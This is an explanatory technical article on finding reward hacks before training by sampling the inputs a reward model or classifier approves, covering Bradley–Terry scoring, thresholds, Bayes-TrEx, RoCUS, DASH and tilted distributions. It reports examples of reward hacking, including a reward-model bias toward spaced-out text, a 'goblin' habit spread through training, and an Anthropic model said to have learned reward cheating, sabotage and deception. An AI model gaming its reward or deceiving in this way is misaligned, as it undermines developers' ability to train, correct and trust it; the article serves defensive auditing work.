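# Sampling the inputs a reward model or classifier approves, to find reward hacks before training

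## What does it mean for a model to approve an input?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how well people would like that response compared with others. Developers of language models use it in place of human raters, who are too slow and expensive to judge every response in a training run. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A classifier can fill the same role. It sorts inputs into classes such as "correct" and "incorrect", and the policy earns a reward when the classifier labels its response "correct".

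Reward models and classifiers both make mistakes, and training can amplify the ones that score bad inputs too highly. If a reward model gives high scores to some kind of bad response, the policy may learn to produce that kind of response often. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend and would not endorse. One way to catch these mistakes early is to collect many inputs that the scorer rates highly, before any policy trains against it, and check for ones that don't deserve their scores. Much of the difficulty is in defining "rates highly" and searching such a large space of inputs.

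### Where the scores come from

Most reward models for text learn from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links such choices to scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training then minimizes the average of

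$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. The loss is large when the network scores the rejected response higher, so each training step pushes the two scores toward the rater's order. In practice, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers take an existing language model, attach a small linear layer that reads off one number at the end of the text, and usually make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe that set the pattern around the launch of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for training the policy against it.

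A reward model's scores reflect its raters' habits as well as their judgment. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who favor familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly, so the fitted reward includes it. The reward model can then reproduce the raters' choices exactly and still score the worse response higher, which happens whenever the habit outweighs the difference in quality that the raters noticed.

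A classifier is trained on individual examples rather than pairs. Each example is labeled 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the network learns to output the probability that the label is 1. Somebody then picks a threshold to turn that probability into a decision. At 0.5, the classifier accepts any response it rates as more likely correct than incorrect. At 0.9, it rejects more bad responses, but also more good ones. Image classifiers do the same with more classes, assigning a probability to each. In mathematics and coding, an ordinary program often replaces the classifier. It compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0.

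### Training a policy against the scorer

The usual objective for training a policy $\pi$ on a learned reward has two terms:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average score. The second penalizes the policy, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from $\pi_0$, the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the starting model gives answers of a certain kind 1 percent of the time, and the trained policy gives only answers of that kind, in the same relative proportions as before. The policy has then moved $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

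This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) builds on. It is the starting distribution $\pi_0$ reweighted, or tilted, toward high scores. Every extra $\beta$ points of score multiply a response's weight by $e$, whether or not the response deserved those points.

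With a pass/fail scorer, a common algorithm has the policy write a group of responses to one prompt and then raises the probability of those that beat the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that this amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including wrong answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that such training often uses little or no KL term, so that term may not limit how far the policy moves.

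High accuracy on a fixed test set gives little assurance that a model's approvals are reliable. In one experiment in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small trained checker with strong test results supplied the reward for a training run on mathematics, while GPT-4o graded samples of the policy's work as an independent reference. After about 450 training iterations, the checker's reward stopped tracking GPT-4o's grades, which later fell steeply, and the run collapsed.

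### Approved sets and false approvals

Fix a prompt $x$ and a threshold $\tau_x$. The approved set is every response that scores at or above the threshold, and the level set at score $s$ is every response that scores exactly $s$:

$$A_x = \{\, y : r(x,y) \ge \tau_x \,\}, \qquad L_x(s) = \{\, y : r(x,y) = s \,\}$$

An image classifier takes no prompt, and a level set is all the images that receive the same class probabilities. Exact ties are rare when scores are finely graded, so in practice a level set is all the inputs whose scores fall within a narrow range.

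Now let $G_x$ be the responses that a careful human judge would accept. The false approvals are what remains of the approved set without them:

$$H_x = A_x \setminus G_x$$

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that then ranked first on a leading benchmark, often scores a response higher when its words are separated by three spaces. In one batch of political questions, the extra spaces raised the score by 0.41 on average, while a strong language model acting as judge preferred the spaced-out version 3 percent of the time. If the approval threshold falls between the two scores, the reward model approves the spaced-out copy but not the original.

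Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer cannot detect $H_x$ from the training run's records alone. They consider a pass/fail checker that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. The policy's expected reward is then the probability that its response lands in $A_x$, regardless of how that probability splits between $G_x$ and $H_x$. Changing which accepted responses are truly correct would leave every verdict, reward and gradient the same. A monitor with only those records is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm whether there are no hacks or many. Samples from the approved set also can't reveal hacks until a person, or a model with some independent grasp of the task, judges them.

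### A threshold belongs to one prompt

The subscript on $\tau_x$ matters. Add to every score a quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

and since the Bradley–Terry loss contains nothing but such differences, it does not change at all. Say a reward model gives two answers to a tax question scores of 3 and 1, and two poems on request scores of 13 and 11. A threshold of 5 approves both poems and neither tax answer. Another reward model could give the poems 3 and 1 as well. It would fit the raters' choices equally well, and the same threshold would approve nothing. As far as the loss is concerned, equal scores on different prompts mean nothing.

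In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this matters in six open reward models. For each model, they set a threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a collection of responses with human ratings. For five of the six models, the same threshold kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half, but 46 to 60 percent of the responses in a sister dataset, HelpSteer2. Better responses in HelpSteer2 might explain some of that jump, but they would not explain why, on the same data, differences between prompts made up 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the models' scores and essentially none of the variance in the human ratings.

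The offset does carry some information, though. Reward models evidently learn something about which prompts have good answers, but not reliably enough to base a threshold on. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score and again kept the top 30 percent of HelpSteer responses, the selection got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest loss came from a model trained on pairs, whose loss function gave it no reason to make scores comparable across prompts.

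Other kinds of training data would determine the offset. A model trained to predict absolute ratings is penalized for a wrong offset, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory allows raters to compare responses to different prompts. For an existing reward model, the practical remedy is a reference answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues count a response as good if raters would prefer it to a chosen reference $y^{\text{ref}}$ for the same prompt, which has probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y^{\text{ref}}))$. The offset cancels, so the threshold corresponds to a probability of being preferred to the reference. Setting $\tau_x$ to the reference's own score requires a probability of at least 50 percent, and requiring 90 percent means adding $\ln 9$, about 2.2 points.

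The choice of reference depends on what the reward model is for. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, where a refusal is a poor standard, they drew 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores. Conveniently, the approved set then contains about 15 percent of what the starting model would write.

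### The space is too large to list

A complete audit would go through every possible response and write down the false approvals. Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is ordinary. The number of strings of just twenty tokens, roughly fifteen English words, is

$$128{,}000^{20} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{102}$$

A machine that had scored a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than $10^{27}$ by now. Scoring every possible image would take even longer, because a small color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about $10^{362{,}500}$ possible versions.

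Nor would a plain count be much use, since nearly all of those strings are gibberish. What a developer wants to know is how much of the *plausible* text a reward model wrongly approves, and that requires a base distribution $p_0$, a rule that gives each input a probability. For text it is typically a language model that has not yet trained against the reward, and for pictures an image generator. The size of the approved set is then its probability under that distribution:

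$$p_0(A_x) = \sum_{y \in A_x} p_0(y \mid x)$$

From here on, "the full space" means the space as weighted by some base distribution. The choice of base distribution affects what a search can find. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. A chat model rarely gives that response, so sampling from one would probably miss the flaw, while sampling from a base distribution with more junk text would find it quickly. Neither search would show whether a policy would find the colon in training.

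### Why look before training

Reward flaws are harder to fix when they are found late, as a case from OpenAI shows. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's responses 175 percent more often than before. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. The habit had also spread to conversations where nobody had selected the personality. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it needed a written instruction to limit its mentions of goblins.

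Fixing even that harmless flaw took months and several separate repairs. The comparison that exposed it needed only the reward and a stock of responses, so in principle OpenAI could have made it before training, if someone had thought to check for goblins. Training spreads a flaw from the scorer to the policy, to any data the policy writes, and perhaps to the next model. More serious hacks may not be fixable at all. The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage* reports that standard training on human feedback only partly corrected an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on its rewards and gone on to sabotage and deceive. The model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work.

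Researchers have four main ways to search a scorer for such flaws directly. Adversarial optimization alters an input step by step to maximize the score or make the scorer err. Feature visualization synthesizes an input that strongly activates a chosen unit, direction or output of the network. Model inversion reconstructs inputs or training data from a network's outputs or internal activations. Sampling draws many inputs that are plausible under the base distribution and receive similar scores, or scores above a threshold, so that an examiner can see what they have in common.

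## How can one sample the inputs a classifier scores alike?

Test sets are a poor place to look for rare mistakes. A classifier that gets 99 percent of 10,000 test images right makes only 100 errors, and it may have been confident about just a few of them. In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed generating the missing examples. Their method takes a classifier, a source of plausible images and a target list of class probabilities, and produces new images to which the classifier gives roughly those probabilities. The same four MIT researchers had tried a simpler version on handwritten digits and on drawings of houses and rockets in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020).

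All of these classifiers are tiny compared with a modern reward model, which makes each step of the sampling easy to follow and the failures easier to diagnose.

### An exact target has no volume

Write $f(x)$ for the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives image $x$, and $\mathbf{p}$ for the target list. For a classifier of clothing, the target might be 1 for "bag" and 0 for everything else, or 0.5 each for "bag" and "ankle boot". The aim is to draw images from the distribution

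$$p(x \mid f(x) = \mathbf{p}) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\; p(f(x) = \mathbf{p} \mid x)$$

This distribution is a posterior, the base distribution $p_0$ conditioned on the image receiving the target probabilities. The factor $p_0(x)$ gives more weight to plausible images, and the other factor gives zero weight to every image outside the level set.

The simplest way to sample images that the classifier scores alike is to draw images from $p_0$ and keep the matches, but this discards nearly every draw when matches are rare. The usual alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that spends time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. In its simplest form, random-walk Metropolis, each step proposes a small random change to the current image. The program then divides the probability density at the proposed image by the density at the current one. If the ratio is above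 1, the walk moves to the proposed image. If the ratio is below 1, it moves with probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays where it is.

This procedure fails if the target must be matched exactly. Class probabilities vary continuously, so the images that match a target exactly usually form a set of zero measure, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. A random step has no chance of landing on that set. Everywhere else the density is zero, so the ratio is zero divided by zero and doesn't indicate whether a step moved closer to the target. Methods that follow the slope of the density also fail, because the density is zero all around and has no slope to follow.

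### Blurring the target

Booth and colleagues get around this by adding imaginary noise to each class probability, which gives a noisy list $u$:

$$u_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(x)_i,\ \sigma^2\big), \qquad \sigma = 0.05$$

They then ask for images whose noisy list equals the target. The posterior becomes

$$p(x \mid u = \mathbf{p}) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-\mathbf{p}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

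where $\|f(x)-\mathbf{p}\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences across classes. Every plausible image now has some weight, and the weight rises smoothly toward the level set.

If the target is 1 for "bag" and 0 for "ankle boot", and the classifier rates an image 0.95 bag and 0.05 ankle boot, the squared differences add up to 0.005. Since $2\sigma^2$ is also 0.005, the image gets a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent of what a perfect match would get. At 0.90 and 0.10 the weight is $e^{-4}$, about 2 percent, and at an even split it is $e^{-100}$. Even a weight that small is useful, because the walk depends only on ratios of weights. An image at 0.55 and 0.45 has $e^{19}$ times the weight of one at an even split, so a step in that direction is almost certain to be accepted.

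The earlier paper blurred the target with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. Its density can be zero or infinite when the target contains an exact 0, and the targets in that paper all avoid 0 and 1. Either kind of blurring lets samples miss the target. When Booth and colleagues asked for drawings that their classifier rated 99.9 percent likely to be houses, the samples averaged 94.9 percent and the lowest was 84.1 percent, because plausible images slightly off the target outweighed less plausible ones right on it.

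A small $\sigma$ keeps samples close to the target but brings back the original difficulty, while a large one lets in images that score too far from it. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020), which adapts the method to robots, replaces the hand-picked $\sigma$ with a setting that is easier to interpret. The developer chooses a fraction $\alpha$, and the program finds the $\sigma$ for which the range within $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$ of the target holds that fraction of the base distribution. (The $\sqrt{3}$ comes from replacing the bell curve with a flat distribution of the same standard deviation.) Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 therefore samples roughly the 1 percent of plausible cases closest to the target. By the same conversion, a $\sigma$ of 0.05 acts like a window extending about 0.087 from the target, so a target of 1 for "bag" comes close to sampling the approved set at a threshold of 0.91.

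### Walking through a generator's latent space

Images still have too many dimensions after blurring, an obstacle Booth and colleagues list on their conference poster. Even a small grayscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers. Random changes to the pixels turn a picture into static long before they produce a different plausible picture. There is also no formula for $p_0(x)$, which measures how plausible a given grid of pixels is.

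An image generator $G$ solves both problems. It turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent vector, into an image, and nearby latent vectors usually give similar images. Booth and colleagues used two common kinds. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into latent vectors and reconstruct them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to draw images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Both take latent vectors from a standard bell curve, whose density is known exactly, so the walk can take place among latent vectors instead of pixels:

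$$p(z \mid u = \mathbf{p}) \;\propto\; p(z)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(G(z))-\mathbf{p}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the earlier paper's digit experiments, $z$ had only five numbers. *TR0N* (2023), a method for steering image generators, starts from a posterior of the same form and notes that sampling $z$ from it and passing the sample through $G$ is enough to produce images that follow the desired distribution. In practice, *TR0N* got better pictures by replacing that posterior with other weightings. That may suit someone who wants attractive images of a given class, but it is a drawback for an audit because the samples no longer appear in proportion to their plausibility.

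The remaining choice is the sampling algorithm. Random-walk Metropolis needs only the classifier's output, so it works with any classifier and any generator, including an ordinary graphics program. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also uses derivatives. It treats the current latent vector as a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high, gives the ball a random push, follows its path for several small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position. It can travel farther per move and works better with long latent vectors, but it needs derivatives through both the classifier and the generator. These are available for neural generators, but not for text made of discrete tokens or for the graphics software behind CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders.

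Each Metropolis step requires generating one image and running the classifier on it once. A Hamiltonian step requires doing both several times and computing derivatives. The compute needed per sample depends mostly on how many steps the sampler discards. In their 2020 experiments, Booth and colleagues ran many walks in parallel and kept only the last position of each, so every sample required a whole walk. Zhou and colleagues kept most positions after an initial warm-up and found that a few thousand were usually enough to represent the distribution. Collecting that many requires little compute with a digit classifier that takes well under a millisecond per image, but much more with a scorer that has billions of parameters.

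### Removing a class

Nearly all the images that a classifier confidently calls bags will be bags, so sampling them turns up few mistakes. If 1 percent are not bags, an examiner has to look through about a hundred samples to find each mistake. *Bayes-TrEx* addresses this by training the generator on every class except one, which the earlier paper had proposed as future work. The sampler then looks for images that the classifier confidently assigns to the missing class. Any it finds should be false approvals, because the generator never learned to produce images of that class.

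In the notation used for reward models, let $p_{-c}$ be the base distribution without class $c$. All the correct approvals have probability close to zero under it, so

$$p_{-c}(A) \approx p_{-c}(H)$$

and sampling from the approved set $A$ is the same as sampling from the false approvals $H$. The classifier's own outputs could never have made that separation, for the reason Moya, Thornley and Lin prove for training records. The extra information comes from the labels on the generator's training data. People had already sorted the bags from the shoes, and leaving out the bags puts their judgment into the sampler.

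Fashion-MNIST, for example, contains 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. To search for images that a classifier mistakes for bags, one trains a generator on the other nine categories and sets the target for "bag" to 1. The walk starts at a random latent vector, which the generator might turn into a coat or a sandal. Later it reaches an image of a shoe that the classifier rates 0.90 bag and 0.10 ankle boot. The table shows illustrative next steps. The logarithm of each image's weight is $-\|z\|^2/2$, which measures plausibility, minus the penalty for missing the target.

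| Latent vector | $\|z\|^2$ | "Bag" | "Ankle boot" | Log weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2 − 4 = −6 |
| Proposal A | 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2.5 − 1 = −3.5 |
| Proposal B | 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −3 − 1 = −4 |
| Proposal C | 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | −2.5 − 9 = −11.5 |

Proposal A is slightly less plausible than the current image but matches the target much better, so the walk moves there immediately. B matches as well as A, but the generator produces such images less often, so the walk would accept a move from A to B with probability $e^{-0.5}$, or 61 percent. It would accept a move from A to C about once in 3,000 tries. After thousands of steps, the collected images show which kinds of non-bag the classifier classifies as bags, with the more typical ones appearing more often.

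If many of the collected images are chunky shoes, a person can describe this small, specific flaw in a few words after seeing some samples, even if no test image triggers it.

This method has limits. It is designed to produce only mistakes, so the proportion of mistakes among the samples doesn't measure how often the classifier errs in use. A generator can also blend the classes it knows into something that does look like a bag, particularly if it is a VAE, whose images tend to be blurry, so somebody still has to look at the pictures. The method also requires a clean division into classes. A developer can leave the bags out of a clothing dataset, but has no comparable way to leave the good answers out of a language model.

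### Ambiguous images and overconfident models

A developer can also sample images that the classifier scores equally for two classes, which show where the boundary between those classes lies. Booth and colleagues sampled such images because a test set may contain few of them. In the earlier paper's tests on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, images scored equally as 1 and 7 mostly had a short but visible horizontal stroke, and images scored equally as 8 and 9 had a lower loop smaller than the upper one. It is reasonable for a classifier to be unsure about such images. When the researchers sampled for equal confidence in all ten digits, they got faint overlays of several digits, which a blurry VAE produces easily but no person would write.

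Booth and colleagues say their method can also expose overconfidence, which overall accuracy can hide. Suppose classifier A is right on 65 percent of all inputs and classifier B on 60 percent. A developer then samples images that each classifier labels with high confidence, checks the labels, and finds that A is right on 70 percent of its samples and B on 80 percent.

Classifier A can be more accurate overall and still have a higher share of false samples, because overall accuracy averages over every input, including the many where a model is unsure, while the samples come only from the region of high confidence. If one of these classifiers supplied the reward, a policy would be rewarded for reaching that region. Treated as approved sets, A's samples are 30 percent false and B's are 20 percent false, so A would be the worse scorer to train against. A developer would need around 150 independent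 samples per classifier for a ten-point gap to reach two standard errors, and successive positions of a random walk are not independent. The samples also come from a generator, so the two percentages might differ on real images.

### When the search comes back empty

Booth and colleagues could not find ambiguous images with GAN generators or on CLEVR. In the earlier experiments from 2020, when a GAN generated the digits, the final step produced fewer than ten distinct images for the ambiguous targets. A few of those looked like neat handwriting in an unknown alphabet.

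The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. GANs produce sharp images, and many neural networks give a sharp image a probability near 1 for some class, whether or not that confidence is justified. If that explanation is right, the empty result shows that the classifier is hardly ever unsure about images the generator can produce, even when it should be. But an empty result could also mean that the walk failed. If the classifier jumps from near-certainty in one class to near-certainty in another, the even split occupies a region of latent space so thin that random steps pass over it. The probabilities barely change on either side of that region, so the blurred target offers almost no slope to follow.

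Later work in software testing suggests that the search is at least part of the problem. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same kind of ambiguous image with StyleGAN, a more elaborate GAN that controls shape, texture and color through separate layers of its latent vector. Its program, Mimicry, picks a starting image and finds the class that the classifier ranks second. It then mixes in the latent vector of an image from that class, layer by layer, while an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the proportions to even out the two classes' probabilities. Mimicry produced images close to an even split on five datasets, including MNIST and ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. So GANs can produce images on a class boundary, provided the search has a specific target. The comparison with *Bayes-TrEx* is imperfect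 because both the classifiers and the generators differed.

Mimicry's search takes longer as the generator grows. Running 15,000 iterations, enough to produce one finished image, took about 79 seconds on MNIST and 413 seconds on ImageNet. Image quality also fell. Human raters picked one of the two intended classes 88 percent of the time for the MNIST digits but only 25 percent of the time for the ImageNet images. For most of the ImageNet images, the classifier scored two classes about equally, but people saw neither. Such images expose odd behavior in the classifier, but they may be too unlike real images to matter.

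A more basic limit of all these methods is that the sampler can find a classifier's flaws only on inputs the generator can produce. A generator trained on nine kinds of clothing will never produce a suitcase, a patch of noise or a photograph taken in bad light. Even if the classifier labels all three as bags, the search will find only the shoes. In 2020, Booth and colleagues tried widening the base distribution, though they had to think of what to add. They added random circles, which the classifier had never seen in training, to the house and rocket drawings and sampled again. The effects were mostly small, but on ambiguous drawings the classifier's average confidence rose by 4.9 percent.

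### Robots and web photographs

*RoCUS* is the most direct extension of *Bayes-TrEx*. It replaces images with tasks for a robot, such as an arrangement of obstacles, and class probabilities with a measure of behavior, such as how far the robot strays from a straight line. It keeps the blurred posterior and the Metropolis walk. In one test, a robot that had learned to navigate by imitating examples passed obstacles mostly on the left, although nothing in its design favored that side. The researchers restarted the Metropolis walk many times to make sure that the sampler had not caused the pattern. In another test, they sampled the targets that a robot arm reached most successfully and found all of them on the left of a divider. After they made the arm stay farther from the divider, it also reached targets on the right.

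Zhou and colleagues also compared sampling with the simplest alternative, running many random tasks and keeping the few most extreme. They describe a car that swerves hardest for farm animals, less for pedestrians and least for hanging branches. A tester who runs too few trials may never see a farm animal, while one who runs too many will find that the most extreme cases are all farm animals and miss the pedestrians. Sampling keeps all three and includes more examples of the common ones. Similarly, the responses a reward model scores highest out of a million may all exploit one flaw, so a tester who reads only those would miss several others.

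For large models, researchers have mostly kept the goal and dropped the random walk. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for pictures in which a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, reports an object that isn't there. A diffusion model, the kind of generator behind most modern image tools, draws the pictures. Nobody could retrain it without dining tables, then without leopards, and so on for 380 kinds of object, so an independent object detector does the work of the missing class. The program adjusts the generator's input to minimize

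$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"}) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object})\big)$$

which is small when the model sees a leopard and the detector does not. The detector makes mistakes too, so *DASH* discards any picture in which it finds even a faint sign of the object.

*DASH* also addresses the limits of its generator by using each generated picture as a query to find similar real photographs in a collection of billions from the web. It then checks that the model makes the same error on these photographs and groups the ones that look alike. Across three models, Augustin and colleagues collected more than 950,000 real images in over 19,000 groups. One group consisted of photographs of beads that PaliGemma, a model from Google, misidentified as leopards. The researchers also tried searching the web directly for scenes that a language model suggested might fool AI models in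 general. For PaliGemma, this found 1,892 groups, while optimizing pictures against the model first led to 3,895. Because *DASH* optimizes each picture instead of sampling it, the size of a group reflects how many similar photographs the search retrieved, not how often the model would make that error in use.

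## How is a text reward model sampled?

The image methods don't carry over directly to text. A response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a sampler can't adjust it in small steps the way it adjusts a latent vector. A language model partly makes up for this, because a program can use it to compute the exact probability of any response under the base distribution.

Random walks can sample discrete data. In *Exploring Non-Convex Discrete Energy Landscapes*, Zheng, Du and colleagues (2025) run two walks at once, one that explores locally and one that explores more widely, and let them swap positions so that the local walk doesn't get stuck. They tested this on models from physics and on small neural networks, but not on reward models. Samplers for language models mostly build a response from left to right, as the model itself does.

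### Three distributions to aim for

For a prompt $x$ and a starting model $\pi_0$, a sampler can aim for any of three distributions:

$$p_{\ge t}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) \ge t]$$

$$p_{s}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[\,|r(x,y) - s| \le \varepsilon\,]$$

$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

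The threshold distribution $p_{\ge t}$ is the base model restricted to the approved set. The share of its samples that a human judge rejects estimates how much of the approved text is falsely approved. Samples from the band distribution $p_s$ all have nearly the same score, so comparing the good and bad answers among them shows which differences the reward model ignores.

The tilted distribution $\pi^*_\beta$ has no cutoff, so every response stays possible. It also avoids comparing scores across prompts. Adding an offset $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ multiplies every weight by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The scale of the scores still matters, since doubling them all has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

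### Why tilting previews a trained policy

The tilted distribution is also the exact solution of the usual KL-penalized objective for training a policy $\pi$. To see why, write $Z(x)$ for the sum that normalizes the weights:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Then $\pi^*_\beta = \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and rearranging gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_0) + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the $\pi_0$ terms:

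$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*_\beta$. Any other policy falls short of this maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*_\beta$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this derivation in an appendix and builds a popular training method on the result.

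*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats $\pi_0$ as a prior belief about what to write and $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence, which makes $\pi^*_\beta$ the posterior. The paper separates defining this posterior from approximating it. A developer can approximate it by training a policy or by sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer who has a reward model and a starting model can therefore look at the optimal policy's responses before training anything.

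The preview shows the optimum, but real runs may stop elsewhere. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the policy approaches the posterior only as training converges, and that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. A policy also can't learn from the score of a rare response it never writes.

Without the KL term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among responses that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

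### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a prompt has four kinds of answer. The base model gives a plain correct answer 70 percent of the time and a correct answer with padding 25 percent of the time. It supports its answer with a fabricated quotation 4.99 percent of the time, and once in 10,000 responses it writes garbage that the reward model scores very highly. The table shows each kind's share of the samples under each target.

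| Answer | Score | Base model | Score 3 or more | Band at 3 | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correct | 2 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 43.1% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Padded correct | 3 | 25% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 41.8% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Fabricated quotation | 3 | 4.99% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Garbage | 9 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0 | 6.7% | 97.6% | 100% |

For $\beta = 1$, the four weights are $0.70\,e^2 = 5.17$, $0.25\,e^3 = 5.02$, $0.0499\,e^3 = 1.00$ and $0.0001\,e^9 = 0.81$. They add up to 12.01, so garbage makes up $0.81/12.01$, or 6.7 percent, of samples. Halving $\beta$ squares every exponential, which multiplies the weight of garbage by about 8,100 and the weight of the answers at score 3 by only 20. Garbage makes up more than half of all samples once $\beta$ falls below about 0.71.

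Each target can miss a reward hack. In the band at 3, one sample in six contains a fabricated quotation, alongside honest answers with the same score, but the band can never contain garbage. The threshold target includes garbage, but only once in 3,000 samples. Tilting with $\beta = 0.5$ makes garbage very common but reduces fabrication to about one sample in 330. If the developer then fixed the reward model's score for garbage, fabrication would rise to 12.6 percent of samples at the same $\beta$. A sensible audit would therefore use several values of $\beta$ and a few bands, and sample again after each repair.

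### Rejection and best-of-n

Rejection sampling, the simplest method for images, also works for text. It draws responses from the base distribution and keeps the matches, and Korbak and colleagues point out that ordinary output filters work the same way. The kept responses follow the threshold or band distribution exactly, and the fraction kept estimates the size of the approved set. In the example, a threshold of 3 keeps three responses in ten, while a threshold of 4 keeps one in 10,000.

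Rejection sampling can also produce the tilted distribution. It keeps each response with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score that any response gets. With $\beta = 1$, it keeps about one response in 675. But nobody knows $r_{\max}$ for a real reward model, and nothing signals that a guess is wrong. A developer who had never seen a score above 3 might use 3 as the maximum and keep every response that scored 3 or more. Garbage would then make up 0.02 percent of the samples instead of 6.7 percent.

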